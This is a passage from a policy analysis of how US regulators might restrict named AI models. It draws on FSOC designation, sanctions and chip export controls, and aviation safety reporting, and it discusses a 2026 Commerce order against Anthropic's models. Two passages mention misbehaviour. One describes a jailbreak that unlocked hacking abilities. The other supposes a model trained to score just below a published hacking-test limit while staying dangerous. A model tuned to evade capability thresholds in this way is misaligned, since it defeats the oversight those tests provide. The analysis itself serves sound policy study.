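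In November 2023 the council reversed course on its 2019 guidance. It stopped putting activities first and dropped both the cost-benefit analysis and the assessment of how likely a company was to fall into distress, arguing that it needed to be able to respond to threats from any source. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by a group of government inspectors general, found that the council selected no companies for designation between December 2019 and July 2024. Its designations committee, which was supposed to meet every quarter, never met in that time. The last eight months of the period came after the reversal, so the 2019 guidance can't be the only reason the council didn't use its power to designate companies.

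On March 25, 2026, the council voted unanimously to propose returning to most of the 2019 approach, according to Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). The proposal would also make designation harder. The 2023 definition of a threat to financial stability covers anything that could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support the economy, while the proposed one would cover only what could severely damage the economy. Before designating a company, the council would identify steps that the company or its regulators could take to remove the risk, and would generally expect them to finish within 180 days.

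The investment fund industry welcomed the proposal in ICI's *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026), unsurprisingly, since designation could affect its members. At the end of July, CIGFO described the changes as not yet final. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) reports votes only on the council's budget and minutes at its September meeting. The 2023 guidance therefore still seems to be in force.

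These reversals weaken the case for relying on published guidance alone. A company that told the council about a risk in 2022, expecting regulators to deal with the activity first, would have lost that assurance a year later. The ten factors and the right to a hearing have lasted because Congress wrote them into law.

Regulating activities could also make companies less reluctant to report a dangerous practice, because the company that reports it wouldn't be the only one restricted. If an AI developer told officials that its model could write attack code, they might require every developer to vet the users of such tools instead of withdrawing that developer's model. This helps less when only one developer has the capability, because the rule then affects only that developer.

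### What an AI regulator could copy

The most useful features for AI are probably the private review and the way to get a designation lifted. A developer has less to fear from telling officials about a dangerous ability if its name stays confidential until they decide and it knows how to get a restriction lifted. In the earlier example of named orders, announcing an ability added $250m to the developer's expected loss but gained it only $200m. If a clear way to get the restriction lifted cut its cost from $1,000m to $250m, announcing would add only about $63m to the expected loss, and the developer would be better off announcing.

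Published factors and a hearing would help with AI models too, but they work better in finance because the facts are easier to establish. Auditors check a company's accounts, and other regulators already hold much of the data, which the council has to use where possible before demanding more. A company can therefore hide little by staying silent. It can also use evidence to show that it shouldn't be designated, which is one reason MetLife submitted so many pages. An AI developer can rarely clear its model with evidence, and officials have no audited figures to use instead.

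Balance sheets also change gradually. A bank with $40 billion in assets that grows by 10% a year takes more than two years to reach $50 billion, so regulators can anticipate it. But a new AI model may pass a hacking test that the previous version failed completely. A 17-month review would take longer than most developers keep their lead, and by the time of an annual review, a newer model may have replaced the restricted one. The council can act faster in an emergency. An AI regulator would need that kind of power much more often, with the hearing held soon after the restriction instead of before it.

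AI developers would also need a different way to get restrictions lifted. GE could sell its loans, but a developer can't reliably remove an ability from a trained model. The developer can instead improve the safeguards, limit who has access, or wait until defenders have repaired their systems or other models can do the same things. Anthropic got the June controls lifted, but no published rule had set out what it had to do.

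## Sanctions and export controls: lists of names and technical limits

The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models under export law. For decades, American officials have used that law to put named people and companies on lists and to restrict any product above a stated technical limit, whichever company makes it. Companies have found ways around both kinds of restriction.

### Dangerous buyers and dangerous products

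The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the main US sanctions list. OFAC freezes the US property of the people and companies on the list, and Americans generally may not do business with them. The Commerce Department's Entity List is milder. Exporters need a licence to send a listed company anything that falls under US export rules. Commerce created the list in 1997 to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and later extended it to other threats to national security and foreign policy.

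The Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, describes in *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) how a company gets onto the Entity List. A committee of officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and sometimes the Treasury must have reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company has acted against US security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. The committee does not need proof that the company broke a law.

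A list of names makes sense when the risk comes from particular buyers. If one company uses a machine part to build missiles while most factories use it harmlessly, restricting the part everywhere would hurt all the others. A technical limit makes more sense when officials can't tell which customers in a country will pass a product on to its military. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2022) introduced such a limit for AI chips sold to China. It applied to every chipmaker, so neither Nvidia nor AMD could complain of being singled out.

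### Listed firms and their affiliates

A listed company can often keep buying through a company it owns. Under the Entity List's original standard, a listing covers a company's branches in the same country but not a legally separate foreign subsidiary. Commerce can add the subsidiary to the list, but the owner can then set up another. By 2025, Commerce was frequently publishing new rules just to add affiliates.

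The Treasury addresses this problem with an ownership test. Since 2008, it has presumed that sanctions on a person also cover any company that is at least half owned by that person. Suppose two sanctioned businessmen each own 30% of a shipping company. Until August 2014, according to White & Case, the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, informally advised that sanctions did not automatically cover such a company, because neither owner held half. OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons Whose Property and Interests* (2014) changed the test to add the stakes together, so sanctions now cover the shipping company because sanctioned people own 60% of it.

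Commerce adopted a similar rule for the Entity List in September 2025, which also applies through chains of ownership. If a listed company owns half of a second company, which owns half of a third, the rule covers the third company too, although the listed company has only a quarter of the economic interest in it. A listed owner could still reduce its stake to 49% and keep control in practice, so Commerce treats a large minority stake as a warning sign and can add the partly owned company to the list by name.

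Exporters must find out who owns their customers, and they are liable for a forbidden shipment even if they didn't know who the owner was. An exporter that can't establish ownership must resolve the question, apply for a licence or find an exemption before it ships. An AI developer, by contrast, can gain by not testing its model if the law fines only developers who knew about a dangerous capability.

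Commerce suspended the ownership rule for a year in November 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to US-China trade talks.

In the meantime, Commerce has to name affiliates one at a time again. On November 23, it added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the list, three of them with "Megaspeed" in their names, according to 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026).

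An order against a named AI model has the same weakness. A developer could retrain the model slightly and release it under a new name, and a shareholder register would not show how much of the old model is in the new one.

### Chips built to fit the limit

Under the 2022 chip rule, a chip needed a licence only if it reached the limits on both how many calculations it could do per second and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Data exchange speed matters because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at once. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the data exchange limit as 600 gigabytes per second.

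Nvidia's A100 chip reached both limits. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of the A100's 600. The company said that the chip met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit (Euronews, 2022). Nvidia also adapted its newer H100 for China and sold it as the H800 (Fortune, 2023).

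This was legal, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. But Commerce concluded that such chips could be nearly as good as the restricted ones for training AI models. In October 2023, about a year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the limit on data exchange. It kept the limit on calculations but defined it more clearly, and added a test of performance density.

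*Total processing performance*, the rule's new name for the measure of calculations, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. A chip that does 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800. *Performance density* divides that score by the area of the chip's processing circuits in square millimetres. The table shows how the 2023 rule treated chips for datacentres.

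| Total processing performance | Performance density | Requirement for a sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Notice to Commerce at least 25 days before shipping |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notice to Commerce at least 25 days before shipping |
| Anything lower | – | None under this rule |

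A chip that scores 2,000 needs a licence if its circuits cover 300 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 6.7. At 500 square millimetres the density is 4.0, and the seller only has to give notice. At 700 it is 2.9, and the seller is free to ship. A designer can still avoid the rule by spreading the same performance over more silicon, but the chip then costs more to produce.

Dropping the limit on data exchange was enough to catch the A800 and H800, since both chips already scored at least 4,800, although officials said that the density test would catch them, according to Export Compliance Daily. The density test mattered more for the next workaround, in which a buyer combines many smaller chips. A buyer can still use chips that score just below 1,600, which are unrestricted at any density, but needs three times as many of them as of chips just below 4,800 and has to connect them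 all.

Designers also can't avoid the limit by putting several small chips on one circuit board, because the rule counts the performance of the whole board. An AI regulator must similarly choose whether to test a model alone or together with its tools and the other models it works with. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* that reviews should cover the whole system, because some dangers arise only when the parts are combined.

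The 2023 rule sets technical limits, but it also depends partly on what a company says about its product. Chips that a company neither designed nor marketed for datacentres get lighter treatment, and according to CSET, officials look at press releases and data sheets as well as the hardware to decide which chips qualify. A chipmaker with a powerful gaming chip therefore has a reason not to advertise what it could do in a datacentre. The effect is probably small, because the hardware also counts, and chips that score 4,800 or more require at least notice however the company advertises them.

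Nvidia openly described its redesigned chip, the A800, as weaker, and it was weaker on the measure Commerce had chosen. The fault was in that measure, not in any understatement by Nvidia. An AI developer could similarly train a model to score just below a limit on a published hacking test, report the true score and still sell a model that is dangerous in other ways.

### Private letters before public rules

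Commerce can restrict one company's exports by sending it an is-informed letter, without publishing anything. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) traces the letter that Nvidia received in August 2022 to section 744.21 of the export regulations. That section lets Commerce require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that military users in countries such as China or Russia will get a product. Just Security describes another basis in the Export Control Reform Act, for exports that may help develop weapons of mass destruction.

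Lowenstein Sandler wrote in 2022 that Commerce rarely sent such letters. In 2026, Just Security described their use for chips and chipmaking equipment as fairly regular and said they often come before broader, public restrictions.

The Commerce Department's 2022 letter to Nvidia combined named chips with a technical limit. Commerce told the company on August 26 that it needed an export licence, effective immediately, according to the securities filing quoted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (2022). The letter named the A100 and the forthcoming H100, and it also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100's performance in both calculation and data exchange (Converge Digest, 2022). The letter already contained most of a general criterion, and six weeks later the public rule of October 7 applied the same two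 kinds of measurement to every company.

The public learned about the letter from Nvidia, not from the government. Nvidia and AMD both reported new restrictions on August 31, and Nvidia warned investors that it could lose up to $400 million in sales, according to Fortune (2022). A privately held AI developer may have no duty to disclose such a letter. If it chose not to, its rivals couldn't learn from the letter what officials consider dangerous.

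A private letter can also give its recipient a head start. Nvidia learned roughly where the limit would be from the August letter. It said that production of the A800 began in the third quarter of 2022, which was either before the public rule or within about three weeks after it.

In 2023 Commerce announced its new chip rule first, on October 17, and gave most companies until November 17 to comply. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reports that on October 23 Commerce told Nvidia the controls on its most powerful datacentre chips applied at once. Commerce had explained in the rule that long delays let Chinese buyers stockpile, which would be a good reason to shorten the wait for the largest seller.

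In April 2025, officials told Nvidia that it would also need a licence to sell China the H20, a chip it had designed for that market to satisfy a published rule. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* reports that Nvidia received the notice on April 9 and learned five days later that the requirement would last indefinitely. Because Nvidia lost the chip's market through a private notice, chipmakers can't fully rely on a published limit, even if they comply with it.

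US policy has since loosened again in some respects. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department approved licences to export more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, though the records don't show whether any were delivered.

A private order can quickly become a fair general rule if officials know from the start what they want to measure, as they did with chips. When Commerce restricted Anthropic's two models in June, it published no comparable measure that OpenAI or Google could have used to judge whether their own models were dangerous enough to restrict.

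### Key lengths and secret methods

In the 1990s, US officials feared that strong encryption would stop intelligence agencies from reading foreign messages. For several years, American companies could easily export ordinary commercial software only if its encryption keys were 40 bits or shorter. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A computer that tries a million keys per second needs about 13 days to try every 40-bit key, but about 2,300 years to try every 56-bit key.

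Companies could check their software against the export limit by counting the bits in its encryption key, without knowing which codes the NSA could break or how. Some sold a strong version at home and a 40-bit version abroad. De Mooy uses encryption and computer hardware as examples of a long practice in export law, in which the government publishes a limit but keeps its assessment methods classified. She proposes the same for AI, with a simple public screen based on computing power or capability, so that a developer can predict before training ends whether officials will want to review its model.

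Publishing the 40-bit limit let companies build right up to it, but this didn't defeat the government's purpose, because a 40-bit key was easy to break. The A800 caused trouble because a chip just below the limit was nearly as useful as one above it. So a limit is safest to publish when the quantity it restricts is a close measure of the danger. Key length was a good measure for the ordinary ciphers of the time, and anyone could check it. No single number measures the danger of an AI model as well, which is one reason to use a published number only to decide which models to examine.

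Even a clear limit can do harm if it is too strict. William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, says strict US controls on encryption and other technologies encouraged foreign buyers to look elsewhere and foreign companies to develop alternatives. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he sees the same risk in the controls on Anthropic's models, but also argues that loose controls let dangerous technology reach China and Russia. He doubts that any policy avoids both problems.

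### Whose help officials need

The main difference from AI regulation is that sanctions officials don't expect help from the companies they list. They get their information from intelligence agencies, foreign governments and the companies that trade with their targets. If a listed company becomes more secretive, officials lose little, because it probably told them nothing before.

The Megaspeed investigation shows how export controls work. According to a joint statement from the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026), Commerce began investigating the Singaporean company in 2024 after its monitoring found signs that sensitive chips might be going to the wrong customers. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and US agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company. The criminal investigation was still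 open in November 2026, but officials could start from the seller's records without waiting for Megaspeed to come forward.

An AI regulator could use suppliers in a similar way. A cloud company knows roughly how much computing power a developer has used, and a chipmaker knows how many chips it has delivered, but neither knows what the finished model can do. To find that out, officials need access to the model, which the developer controls. If they treat the developer like a sanctioned company, they may lose their best source of information about its next model.

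Nvidia's position is closer to that of an AI developer. It is an American company that loses sales because of the controls, and Commerce consulted industry advisory committees extensively when it revised the limits for 2023. But Nvidia can hardly hide what its chips can do, since buyers need the specifications and can measure performance themselves. Officials can therefore restrict its chips without fear of losing that information, whereas restricting an unreleased AI model carries that risk.

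Parts of the chip controls depend on honest reporting. CSET points out that factories making chips for other companies couldn't check from the design files whether a chip exceeded the limits, so they mostly relied on what the customer told them. The 2023 rule therefore gave them a warning sign that was easier to check. The factory had to investigate further if a design would go into a product with more than 50 billion transistors and a certain kind of fast memory.

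Under the later rules, certain advanced chips count as restricted unless someone shows otherwise, and a November 2026 rule left fewer ways to show that, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Officials who depend on a company's word can protect themselves with a presumption like this, based on something they can observe.

The same November rule also rewards reporting. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to five countries where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore. Shipments there to companies with US headquarters or a US parent need no licence if Commerce receives certain reports. An AI regulator could similarly place fewer restrictions on developers that regularly give it test results.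 It would have to check the results, because developers could otherwise qualify by submitting false ones.

### Getting off the list

A listed company has more reason to cooperate if cooperation can get it removed from the list. The Entity List makes removal difficult because the committee can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. The paperwork is a small obstacle by comparison, since Commerce estimates that a removal request takes 15 hours to prepare.

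Suppose five agencies vote on whether to remove a company that has changed its ways, and each has an 80% chance of agreeing. If they decided independently, at least three would agree 94% of the time, but all five would agree only 33% of the time. Now suppose that removal is worth $100 million to the company and the changes cost it $40 million. Under majority voting, the changes have an expected benefit of $94 million, so they are worth making. Under a unanimity rule, the expected benefit is only $33 million, so the company does better to stay on the list and look for other suppliers. Real agencies consult each other, so the true odds will differ, but each agency with a veto reduces the expected benefit of making the changes.

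Requiring unanimity to remove a company from the list is reasonable when officials believe the company is supplying a hostile army, because a mistaken removal could do great harm and they weren't counting on the company's help. But officials will want to test an AI developer's next model, and the same rule would discourage the developer from giving them the help they need.

Removal can be quick. Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025) reports that Arrow Electronics, a large American distributor of electronic parts, received Commerce's approval to resume normal business ten days after it took action. This is one case, and an American company with a lot of business to lose may get faster treatment than a foreign one with little political support in Washington.

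Listed companies also have less reason to cooperate if their treatment depends on diplomacy. When Commerce suspended the ownership rule, it freed thousands of affiliates at once, whether or not they had done anything to reassure officials. An affiliate that had spent money proving its independence from a listed owner gained nothing over one that had waited. AI developers would likewise have less reason to cooperate if officials lifted restrictions because political relations had changed and not because a model had passed a test.

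Commerce also has a milder list, the Unverified List, for companies that have received US goods but where officials could not complete a check on how the goods were being used. A listing doesn't mean that officials believe the company is dangerous. An AI regulator could similarly list developers that haven't let it test a model, and restrict them lightly until the tests are complete. This would work badly if a poor test result led straight to a much harsher restriction, because the developer might then prefer to remain unverified.

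De Mooy instead suggests a maximum length for reviews of AI models, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. Officials would have to justify continuing a restriction, whereas a company on the Entity List has to persuade every agency to end one. A developer could abuse the deadline by handing over its files slowly until time ran out. To prevent this, the review period could start only when officials have the model and the test records they asked for, which would give the developer a reason to hand them over early.

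## When acting on one named model is justified

Rules that treat all developers alike take time to write, and a dangerous model can reach the public before the rules are ready. Executive Order 14409 allowed 60 days just for the cyber tests and threshold, and in 2022 the Commerce Department took six weeks to turn its letter to Nvidia into a public rule. Fable 5 had been public for three days when the June letter arrived.

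### Why officials might not wait for a rule

Some of the harm from waiting is permanent, even when people can't download the model. A developer can switch off a hosted model such as Fable 5, but attackers keep whatever they got from it, such as a list of flaws in a bank's software. They may also keep some of its abilities through *distillation*, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Anthropic has often accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of doing this to its models.

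One model may also be well ahead of the rest. If Anthropic is right that no other model matches Mythos 5 at exploiting software flaws, a general criterion for that ability would have covered the same model as the letter, but later. Complaints about unequal treatment are weak until a rival catches up.

A criterion also covers only the dangers that the people who wrote it thought of. If a model were very good at persuading bank staff to transfer money, the NSA's hacking tests would not detect that ability, and officials would need another way to stop the model while they wrote a new test.

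Some opponents of export controls on AI models accept part of this case. An article in Lawfare calls the instinct to deny rivals access flawed, but concedes that a Mythos-class model whose safeguards had failed could give a hostile actor real advantages against fragile financial systems and infrastructure. Reinsch, the former export control official, writes for CSIS that no technical fix is permanent or foolproof, which weakens the argument that officials can always leave repairs to the developer.

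Suppose officials receive a report of a jailbreak and need two weeks to find out how serious the jailbreak is. If it is serious, attackers will do $5bn of damage in that time. Taking the model down for two weeks costs its users $200m. On these invented figures, officials should act if there is at least a 4% chance that the jailbreak is serious, though that would be far too low a chance to justify a permanent rule. But if attackers can get most of the same help from other public models, withdrawing this one might prevent only a fifth of the damage. The chance that the jailbreak is serious would then have to be at least 20%.

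Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to stop a release. Shortly before the letter, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* and argued that officials should be able to block or reverse a release that fails safety tests. After the letter, the company repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but said it should do so through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

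Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) suggests how Congress could limit an agency's power to restrict a named model. The agency could act only if a report or evaluation was missing, if an evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the developer or an outside evaluator found a significant catastrophic risk. It might also have to ask a court to impose the restriction. If a catastrophe was imminent, the agency could restrict the model before going to court, but the restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

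These limits would probably have prevented the June order, because a warning from Amazon's chief executive is not one of the grounds for action. They would also have delayed officials if the jailbreak had been as bad as officials feared, because an evaluator would have had to confirm it first. Because the developer's own risk assessment can be grounds for action, a developer that honestly reports a serious risk is easier to restrict than one that plays it down. Outside evaluators reduce that problem only if they see enough to reach their own conclusion.

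### Objections to singling out one model

Bruce Schneier's main objection, published on Schneier on Security, is that abilities are rising across AI models. He reports that a company in Prague reproduced the few cyber abilities of Mythos that outsiders could verify, using a smaller, cheaper model with more sophisticated software around it. He expects other frontier models to be at most a few months behind and open models less than a year behind, so a ban only delays the problem.

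Supporters can answer that people repairing software can do a lot in a few months. Schneier accepts that a delay might be useful, though he doubts that governments would use it to agree on anything. But the June order also delayed defenders. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, said in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) that allies were supposed to be using the models for cyber defence at the time. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the EU had waited weeks for an offer of access to Mythos and lost it within days. A delay is much more useful if vetted defenders can keep working, as Lutnick's second letter allowed some US organisations to do.

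Critics also fear retaliation. Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's decision in February to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*) and added that an empty appeal to national security is "not a blank check" for punishing critics (Dent, 2026, *Judge rules that the Pentagon's Anthropic ban was 'illegal and baseless'*). But in September a divided appeals court panel in Washington found that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Morse expects the full court to rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

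Neither ruling decides whether the June order was retaliation too. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. That shows hostility, but Hegseth didn't sign the letter. EFF is sure that the February designation was retaliation, but leaves open whether the export controls were another punishment or just a misguided security measure. According to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, a senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

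Named orders make retaliation easier, although their supporters can fairly say that officials might abuse any power and that the remedy is to limit it. An official who wants to punish one company through a general criterion has to restrict its competitors too, and they will all complain. Under a named order, the competitors may gain customers. Fear of retaliation can also discourage candour, because a government that wants rapid development may take a warning about AI risks as criticism.

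A separate objection concerns free speech. EFF fought export controls on encryption in the 1990s and helped establish that software code is a form of speech. *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* quotes critics who call the June controls a "prior restraint", meaning the government blocks expression in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) warns that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk.

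But if using a model is protected speech, a general rule that withdrew ten models would restrict more speech than an order against one. The objection therefore favors narrow restrictions, whether or not they name a model. It applies specifically to named orders only when officials choose the model because of what its company has said. EFF accepts that real cyber risks may justify limited rules if those rules are rational and evenhanded.

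The R Street Institute argues that nobody can enforce a nationality limit on a cloud service. Users register with an email address, can hide their location with cheap software, and can pass a model's answers to anyone. This is a strong objection to the June order, but officials could instead suspend a named model for everyone or allow only organisations they have vetted, and both are easier to enforce. The institute also warns that unexplained orders will make companies hold back new models. That is an objection to the lack of explanation, because a developer that knows why officials acted can work out whether its own model is at risk.

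Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, also for Cato, raises the principle of generality, which requires the government to treat like cases alike. He argues that if advanced cyber abilities justified the letter, other companies should have received letters too. The only good answer is that their models weren't like the named model, and officials need test results to show that.

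### Limits on an emergency order

An order restricting one named model is easiest to defend when the possible harm is severe and imminent, a general rule would come too late, and no other available model can do the same thing. Officials will rarely be sure of all this on the first day, so the procedure should let them act on a suspicion but require them to check it quickly, in a way that doesn't depend on how much the developer has disclosed. In August 2026, De Mooy proposed standards for the government's review of new models, and most of them would also suit emergency orders.

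She wants officials to identify their legal authority and to give the developer a written explanation of the evidence, the reasoning and the standard they applied, with redactions only for genuine secrets. A developer can't fix or dispute a problem nobody has described to it. The explanation should also estimate the harm, as the judge required in the MetLife case, not just list what the model can do. If the only evidence is the developer's own warning, officials should have to confirm it independently before they extend the order.

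The most important limit on restricting a named model is a comparison with its rivals. Officials would give each model the same tasks, tools, time and number of attempts, and would try equally hard to get past its safeguards. Suppose the named model solves 62 of 100 hacking tasks after a jailbreak, and the best publicly available rival solves 58. Withdrawing the named model would achieve little, and a gap of four tasks could easily be luck. If the best rival solves only 15, the named model is clearly ahead.

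Comparison tests also give developers less reason to stay silent, because officials would test models whose developers had announced nothing. In the earlier example of named orders, announcing an ability cost the developer $250m on average and gained it $200m. If comparison tests raised the chance of a restriction for silent developers from 5% to 15%, announcing would cost only $150m, less than the $200m gain, so the developer would do better to announce. Officials can test only the models they have access to, so a rival's secret internal model would still go untested.

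The order should also expire soon. De Mooy's time limit for reviews, with release as the default, would suit it, as would her closed list of outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed delay to gather evidence, or restriction under a named law. In an emergency, officials might be allowed to issue a seven-day order based on a credible written report. They could extend it to 30 days only with a completed comparison test and the approval of a court or another agency.

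A deadline could force officials to release a dangerous model because their tests ran late. The FDA once faced a similar deadline, with only 60 days to object to a new drug. Extensions solve this problem, but they could let officials keep renewing a weak order. De Mooy suggests logging extensions publicly, requiring notice to Congress or an inspector general when the agency fails to report, and ending the agency's power if the failures continue.

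She would also let the developer appeal to a different government authority, and she would set a condition for lifting the restriction. The developer has to be able to measure whether it has met that condition, such as blocking a certain share of attempts to bypass its safeguards in a specified test. Requiring safeguards that nobody can ever bypass would make the order permanent.

If the comparison shows that several models share the dangerous ability, officials should replace the named order with a rule for all of them. If only one model has it, they can keep the order in force only briefly and repeat the test as rival models improve. In its framework, Anthropic similarly asks that an agency hold all covered models of equivalent capability to the same standards. Just Security warns that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have only private, one-off directives to use.

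### The June order against this list

The Commerce Department kept its letter private, but Bloomberg published a copy on June 16, according to the Harvard Law Review. Outsiders therefore know what Lutnick wrote, but not what evidence officials had or what they discussed internally.

| Limit | What happened in June | What outsiders still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Lutnick cited two legal powers, but neither clearly covers remote use of a model | Whether a court would have accepted them |
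| Written evidence | Lutnick named a risk but gave no supporting facts | What officials had besides Amazon's report |
| Comparison with rivals | Officials published none, and Anthropic later ran its own | Whether officials tested any rival model before acting |
| Short expiry | No known end date | Whether officials had set themselves a date for review |
| Conditions for lifting | None published in advance | Which change persuaded officials |
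| Appeal | No known special procedure, though a customer sued | Whether anyone independent reviewed the decision |
| General rule | A voluntary, secret framework followed in August | Whether officials considered a binding rule |

The legal basis was weak in at least two places. One provision Lutnick cited covers military intelligence users from particular countries, such as Russia, China and Venezuela, yet the letter applied to every foreign national. The department's own past advice also makes it doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Harvard Law Review adds that the department said in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as releasing a technology.

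Rozenshtein considers the legal theory plausible, at least for the model's weights and perhaps for particular dangerous answers. But he notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law didn't cover it. Controlling only the weights would not have affected ordinary users and might have shut out some of the foreign employees needed for the repair.

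Lutnick named a danger without explaining why these two models posed it. Freifeld, writing for Reuters, reported his stated fear of foreign military intelligence, but Bloomberg's report, carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), found that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. In a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo six days after the order, he and three other members of Congress asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision and the results of any tests on other models.

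Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was useful but too narrow to settle the matter, because it covered only what Amazon had found. Officials were worried about what else the same technique might unlock, and testers would have had to try it on much harder tasks to find out. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre could run such tests, but the public might never see the results. De Mooy cites reports that the administration told the centre in June to stop publishing its assessments of models.

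The order ended almost as unclearly as it began. In his letter of June 26, Lutnick credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). When he lifted the remaining controls, he cited Anthropic's agreement to address security risks, work with officials on future releases and report any "malicious activity" it found, 9to5Mac reports. None of these promises has a public measure of success. If Anthropic thinks reporting malicious activity could bring the controls back, it has a reason to define "malicious" narrowly.

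Officials could probably have justified taking Fable 5 down for a few days, since a credible company had sent them a report and the model's own maker had described it as dangerous. Nothing they have published justifies 18 days of controls. Secret evidence, such as evidence of the suspected access by a group linked to China, might justify them, but that access would have been a better reason to cut off one customer than to bar every foreigner.

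The Commerce Department could adopt most of these limits itself by publishing guidance. Frazier and Rozenshtein both want Congress to act instead, and the Financial Stability Oversight Council supports their case, because it has repeatedly changed its own guidance. A developer deciding whether to announce a dangerous ability needs to know which procedure will apply months later, when officials may be alarmed and in a hurry.

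## Protecting developers who report

Clear limits on orders that restrict named models help a developer predict what officials will do with a report, but the developer may still lose a lot by sending one. Regulators in other fields have shifted the earlier calculation in favor of reporting by reducing a company's loss after it reports, raising the chance that officials discover what it hides, or increasing the fine for hiding it.

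### Reporting to an agency that can't punish

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington hit a mountaintop after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

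The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975 and promised not to use reports against the people who sent them. Many in aviation were wary, because it could fine them or suspend their licences. So the FAA asked NASA, which can't punish pilots, to collect the reports instead. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, by Reynard, a former director of the system, describes this history.

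A pilot who breaks a rule sends NASA a form. NASA removes the names and returns the part that identifies the pilot, who can keep it as proof of reporting. The FAA may not use the report to punish anyone. It may still learn of the violation another way and formally record it, but it then waives the fine or suspension on the terms set out in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021):

- the violation was accidental
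- it involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the pilot is incompetent
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
- the pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it

Reynard thinks a reporting system could start without a waiver of punishment, but not without a ban on using reports as evidence. The FAA narrowed its waiver in 1979 after a controversy, and he believes keeping the broader version would eventually have ended the programme.

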